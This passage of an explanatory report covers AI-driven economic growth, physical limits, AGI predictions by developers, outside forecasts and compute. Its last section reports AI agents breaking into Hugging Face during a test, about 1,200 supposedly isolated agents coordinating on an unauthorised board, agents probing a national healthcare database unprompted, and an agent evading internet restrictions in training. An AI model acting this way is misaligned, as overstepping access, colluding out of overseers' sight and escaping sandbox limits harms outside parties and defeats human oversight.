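Estimates of total output show a similar acceleration. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, and almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a growth model with random shocks to estimates going back to 10,000 BC. The model's median projection reached infinity in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the growth process is unstable, not as a literal forecast.

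But economic growth has slowed to about 3% a year since Maddison's peak. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has more than halved, because people in richer countries have fewer children. Kremer's loop has broken because extra output no longer produces many extra people.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson argued that AI could make economic growth explosive, because companies could use the money AI workers earn to build more of them. Suppose an AI worker costs $50,000 to build and earns $50,000 a year after running costs. If its owner reinvests everything, the number of AI workers doubles every year. If the owner reinvests half, the number grows by 50% a year. Davidson defined explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% a year, and he thought this could plausibly happen this century.

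The example assumes that each AI worker's price and earnings stay the same as the number of workers grows. A rush to build them would raise the price of chips and electricity, and each additional worker might find less valuable work. Better ideas from these workers could offset this. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed this argument along with objections such as regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that the evidence didn't justify high confidence.

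Sceptics also question the ancient data, much of which is rough guesswork. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the record may show a few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and industry, instead of one smooth acceleration. If he is right, nobody can date the next jump by extending a curve. In the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant adds that fast and slow periods tend to persist, which Roodman's model leaves out. The participant thinks the recent slow period should make Roodman's date at least 20 to 40 years later.

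Both sides can therefore explain the past century's steady growth. Davidson argues that growth stays steady when output can't be turned into more workers, while sceptics argue that an economy depends on its slowest-improving parts, even after inventions as important as electricity and the computer. We can't tell from the long-run data which explanation is right, because no earlier economy could manufacture workers.

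### Output, productivity and adoption

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, has grown faster recently than it did in the 2010s, but its growth is nowhere near explosive. It was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. At the newer rate, output per hour would double in about 32 years instead of 47.

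The headline figure for the quarter was higher, at 3.6%, because it assumes one quarter's growth continues for a year. Such figures vary a lot from quarter to quarter. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* gives 4.9% for the same quarter of 2025, when productivity was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier.

Economists disagree about how much of the improvement comes from AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He thinks firms are starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article published in The Nightly, gives an estimate of 1.9% for the same year, slightly below the long-run average. It also cites Jason Furman of Harvard,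 who estimates that about 90% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025 came from data centres and related investment. Building data centres adds to output even if nobody finds a profitable use for them.

Firms can also raise output per hour by using their staff and equipment more intensively. Labour productivity grew about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that productivity grew only 0.07% after adjusting for this more intensive use and for the growth of capital. If the adjustment is right, little of the apparent boom came from better technology.

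Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Under Nordhaus's test, this would be a sign of an approaching singularity, but the decline began long before today's AI.

AI adoption is easier to see than its benefits. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* (October 2025) cites a Gallup finding that 19% of American employees used AI at least a few times a week in June 2025. It also cites a report from an MIT AI initiative in which 95% of 52 organisations had seen no return on their AI projects. These figures are over a year old, and the second sample is small. Goldman Sachs found faster productivity growth mainly in technology and related fields such as research and consulting, where workers have some of the best uses for AI.

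The benefits may well arrive later. Electricity and computers took decades to change how businesses worked, partly because firms had to reorganise around them. Cost is another reason for delay. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. AI could therefore keep spreading through the economy for years even if its abilities stopped improving.

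Investors seem to expect large gains. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter calculate that the spending of the five largest American technology companies makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That gain would be in only one sector, though, and the investors could be wrong.

A lag can explain weak productivity figures only for so long. If productivity is still growing 2% a year a decade after AI can do most office work cheaply, the remaining tasks probably limit growth as much as Aghion and colleagues' model suggests.

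### Physical limits

Physics rules out infinite output, but some activities are much closer to their physical limits than others. Aghion and colleagues note that the fastest computers became about 10¹¹ times as fast between the Second World War and 2016. Power stations improved far less and could not have matched that gain. The best gas plants already turn about 60% of their fuel's heat into electricity, so even a perfect one would produce less than twice as much from the same fuel.

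Computation has a limit of its own. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each arithmetic operation. If an operation erases 1,000 bits, an illustrative figure, chips could become about 240,000 times as efficient before reaching the limit. That would take about 36 years if efficiency doubled every two years, or nine years if it doubled every six months. Designs that avoid erasing information could in principle go further.

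People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth intercepts about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. Energy use would equal that sunlight in about 460 years if it grew 2% a year, and in 13 years if it doubled every year. The waste heat would make the planet unbearably hot well before then.

Nordhaus doesn't think such limits rule out a long acceleration, because producers can keep reducing the energy and materials they need. He calculates that a 2015 desktop computer used about ten trillion times less energy per operation than ENIAC, a 1940s computer. But a factory can't reduce the energy needed to melt a tonne of steel by nearly as much. If such processes remain essential, they could slow economic growth long before computers reach Landauer's limit.

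*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a test that takes physical limits into account. The test measures the percentage increase in the speed of improvement when ability rises by 1%. A value that stays above 1 indicates runaway growth, but only while power, memory and data transfer aren't limiting the system. An AI system could pass the test for years and then fail it because the next power station wasn't ready.

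## Developers' ambitions compared with their abilities

Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of the companies building the largest models expect AGI within one to four years. These leaders know more than outsiders do about unreleased models, but their predictions also help them raise money, recruit staff and sell products. Their record on earlier targets gives some idea of how far to trust the new ones.

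### What a stated aim is evidence of

A company that says it will build AGI is describing what it intends to work on. If it also spends billions of dollars, the effort is clearly real. Sarma and colleagues treat such spending as a useful signal, because the people making these bets are well informed and stand to lose money. But the spending shows only that the possible reward seems worth the risk. Suppose a project costs C and success would be worth V. An investor who cares only about the average result should back it if the probability of success, p, is high enough:

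p > C/V

If an AGI project costs $100 billion and success would be worth $2 trillion, a 5% chance of success is enough to break even on average. Investors could therefore put large sums into AGI while expecting most attempts to fail. Many of them may also be funding ordinary products that would sell well without AGI.

Companies have strong reasons to sound confident. *The AI Landscape* (AI Central, 2026) describes a leaked draft of Anthropic's share-sale filing, which listed 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion and commitments to buy $518 billion of computing capacity over the next decade. Anthropic owes most of that money whether or not it uses the capacity. It hoped to sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion, which makes sense only if investors expect AI to become far more useful. Bold aims also help companies hire, since many researchers want to work where they think AGI will be built.

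Developers also face other consequences for false claims. Customers can try a released model within hours. In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public is liable for important misstatements in its registration documents, even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone. Executives have more freedom when they post about their hopes for the future.

The difference is visible at SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. In September, Musk wrote that SpaceX could take "pole position" in AI in about six months, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026). SpaceX was more cautious in its prospectus, where it described renting chips to Anthropic as a way to earn money from unused computing capacity, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* (2026). It also warned investors that it would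 have to balance Anthropic's needs against training its next model, Grok 5.

### Declaring AGI and verifying it

Until April 2026, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft, which began investing in OpenAI in 2019, had commercial rights to its technology that would lapse once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the companies' attempts to make this condition workable. The definition in OpenAI's charter, based on economically valuable work, was too vague for a contract. Under a 2023 agreement, later reported by The Information, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test was easier to apply, but a popular product might pass it without being generally intelligent.

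In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended the revenue-sharing agreement and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would use.

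Six months later, the companies replaced all this with fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) announced the current terms on 27 April. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention the AGI clause, but The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty.

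After the change, OpenAI could talk about AGI without any contractual effect. On 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model with which AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and no panel had to check his statement. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into an index, gave Astra the same score as OpenAI's previous model and ranked it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. But on a new version of the index, introduced on 7 September, Astra tied for first place with Fable 5.1. An index can't settle whether a model is AGI when the model's rank depends this much on the choice of tests.

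### Dated targets and their outcomes

Overconfidence about AI is older than the AI industry. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a human can do. He had no AI company to promote, so commercial incentives can't explain every such mistake.

Musk has often given dates for AI milestones. In April 2024, he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, as Fortune (2024) reported. In September 2025, he wrote that xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5, which was due by the end of that year, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* (2025). When a user asked him a year later how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he answered that it would be Grok 5, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克放话：Grok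 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). On 10 November 2026, he gave Grok 5 another two or three months to surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have also given dates for future AI abilities. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. That month, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel laureates in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that systems able to reach new insights would probably arrive in 2026. In October 2025, he announced OpenAI's goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March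 2028, adding that the company might completely fail to meet them.

| Who and when | Target | Outcome by early December 2026 | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 | Missed | Nobody disputes it |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Missed on most definitions | No agreed judge; Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 57% in October 2025 |
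| Musk, September 2025 | A chance of AGI with Grok 5, due by the end of 2025 | Grok 5 still unreleased on 10 November 2026 | Anyone can check the release; nobody can yet test the model |
| Musk, June 2026 | A completely new model every month for the rest of 2026 | Missed by late September | Asianet Newsable |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 and perhaps nearly all by March 2026 | Missed, apparently even at Anthropic, which put the share at over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic, for its own code; nobody has counted all code |
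| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that reach new insights in 2026 | Met in mathematics | Outside mathematicians, including Tim Gowers |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel laureates in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Open | Nobody yet |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Open | Nobody yet |

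These are well-known predictions rather than a random sample, so counting the misses wouldn't give a meaningful failure rate. Developers have done worse on broad targets than on narrow ones. Amodei predicted the right direction of change but got the dates wrong. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025. Predictions that this share would stay low were much less accurate than his.

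Altman's target for new insights has the best independent support, because mathematicians who didn't work for OpenAI judged the results. The target for a research intern has much less, because OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the outcome itself. People still had to step in during more than half of its agents' successful longer tasks. *2027*, a post on The Random Archivist's personal blog, reports that by August OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day its human researchers worked. That figure doesn't measure how much useful research the agents did.

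The 2028 target will be harder to judge because an automated researcher has to choose good questions as well as carry out instructions. In a convincing test, outside scientists would assess research that agents had planned themselves, as in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues. OpenAI could still announce success using only its internal measures.

### Forecasts from outside the companies

Outside forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, partly because the forecasters were asked about different things. The research group AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions. The website Metaculus combines its users' predictions. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, publishes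 its own models of AI progress, and The Random Archivist describes its latest update.

| Forecast | What would have to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of human labour | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
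| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a text-based Turing test, a language puzzle test and school mathematics, and learns a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI passes a harder Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI automates all coding and matches the research judgement of the best human AI researcher | July 2027 in one extrapolation |

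The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. They gave a median date of 2050 if that happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, or half of 80%. These experts therefore don't think AGI is more likely than not by mid-century, at least by this demanding definition. But the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

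Survey answers can change quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey from just a year before, and that the date for full automation of labour became 48 years earlier. Rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. They also warn that few AGI forecasts have reached their predicted dates, so nobody can say which forecasters have a good record.

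The AI Futures forecast is the closest match to OpenAI's 2028 target for an AI researcher, though its date is earlier. All six of the project's researchers now think such a system is likely in 2027, according to The Random Archivist, and the extrapolation gives a 65% chance by the end of that year. They moved their dates earlier mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic, so their forecast depends heavily on measurements at one company that outsiders can't fully check. It also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development very much.

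OpenAI could meet its target long before 2050 and the experts could still be right about that date, because an AI that excels at research might still be unable to replace a judge or a film director.

### Computing power and results

xAI seems to be the clearest evidence that computing power isn't enough to produce the best models. Its Colossus 2 is the largest known data centre by computing power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it second by electrical power, at 946 megawatts, behind the 1,037-megawatt site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Yet a ranking of coding agents that Musk promoted in September put his company third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, he conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic had released two stronger models the day before, so matching Opus 5.5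 wouldn't have put Grok in the lead.

But xAI owns far more chips than it uses, and some of the computing power that makes its results look poor is running a competitor's models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists the site's users as xAI, Anthropic and Cursor, the coding-software company that SpaceX bought in August. Under the agreements described in SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic rents about 325,000 processors at Colossus 2 and the older Colossus 1 nearby for $1.25 billion a month. The business has since grown, and Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month after the last of the contracted capacity arrived in December, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029, though either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice after early 2027.

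xAI may also have struggled to use its chips well. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Slow connections can leave many chips waiting for one another's results, so a count of chips doesn't show how much of their capacity a developer can use for training.

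The causation could also run the other way. A developer whose models sell well needs more chips and can pay for them, while a less successful one has chips to spare. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Musk's warning that renting out computing power might be more profitable for SpaceX than developing new AI. SpaceX's AI division brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the company's revenue, and much of that came from renting out chips.

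xAI's earlier history is better evidence for the value of computation. Musk founded the company only in 2023. Two years later, it released Grok 4 after the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, and Artificial Analysis briefly ranked the model first. A new company could hardly have caught up so quickly without enormous computing power, though this wasn't enough to keep it in the lead.

In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would have computing power equal to almost 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year. But its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Meta then spent heavily on hiring researchers and started a new line of models called Muse Spark, which has done much better. Meta was also buying more chips in those months, so its recovery doesn't show how much better researchers and methods contributed.

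DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, has achieved strong results with much less computation. Its V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a twelfth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 a few months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat the largest Llama 3.1 model on most benchmarks. In April 2026, Willison described the company's V4 as almost at the frontier for a fraction of the price. By that description, V4 was still behind the leading models, and DeepSeek could learn from methods and models that richer companies had already developed.

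These cases suggest that methods and engineering can outweigh a large difference in computing power between two developers. They are weak evidence against the scaling hypothesis, because a company that uses its chips badly isn't testing the hypothesis. Three companies are also a very small sample, and developers rarely disclose how much computation went into their latest models. Experiments that train the same kind of model at several sizes, as scaling-law studies do, isolate the effect of computation much better.

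### Abilities nobody planned and models held back

Models can sometimes do more than their developers intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had trained its models to be good at cybersecurity, but it hadn't intended them to organise themselves to attack an outside company.

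According to AI Central, OpenAI's agents had also been probing online databases, including Australia's national healthcare database, on their own since at least March. Such incidents show that a system can turn out to be more capable than a list of goals suggests, but not that it is generally intelligent, since an agent can be very skilled at finding weaknesses in software and poor at much else.

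Developers also held back abilities they had intended to build. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models meant for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Days later, it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal safety tests, AI Central reports. Google initially limited its new Gemini 4 Argon to people defending computer systems.

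The restraint mainly delayed progress. According to The Random Archivist, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor's release. In one test, Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model and cut the training time by an average of 43%, compared with 15% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released with its "High" rating for AI self-improvement, so the company had judged that stronger safeguards made the release acceptable.

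Outsiders should be careful with claims about models they can't use. A company can gain prestige by saying that its model is too dangerous to release, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-2 in 2019. But a company that cancels a planned product loses sales, so a cancellation is better evidence of real concern than a warning alone. Cancellations also make it harder to judge developers' abilities from missed targets, because a developer might miss a date by choice.

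Anthropic's conduct was less consistent. On 12 September, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to ETV Bharat. At the time, METR was partway through the study that found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

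Amodei could sincerely want all AI companies to slow down together while Anthropic keeps up its own pace, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. He also proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for the others. But evaluators only observe how fast a company is going. METR had found no shortage likely to stop Anthropic's progress within a year, so if the company slowed down, the most likely reason would be a deliberate decision.
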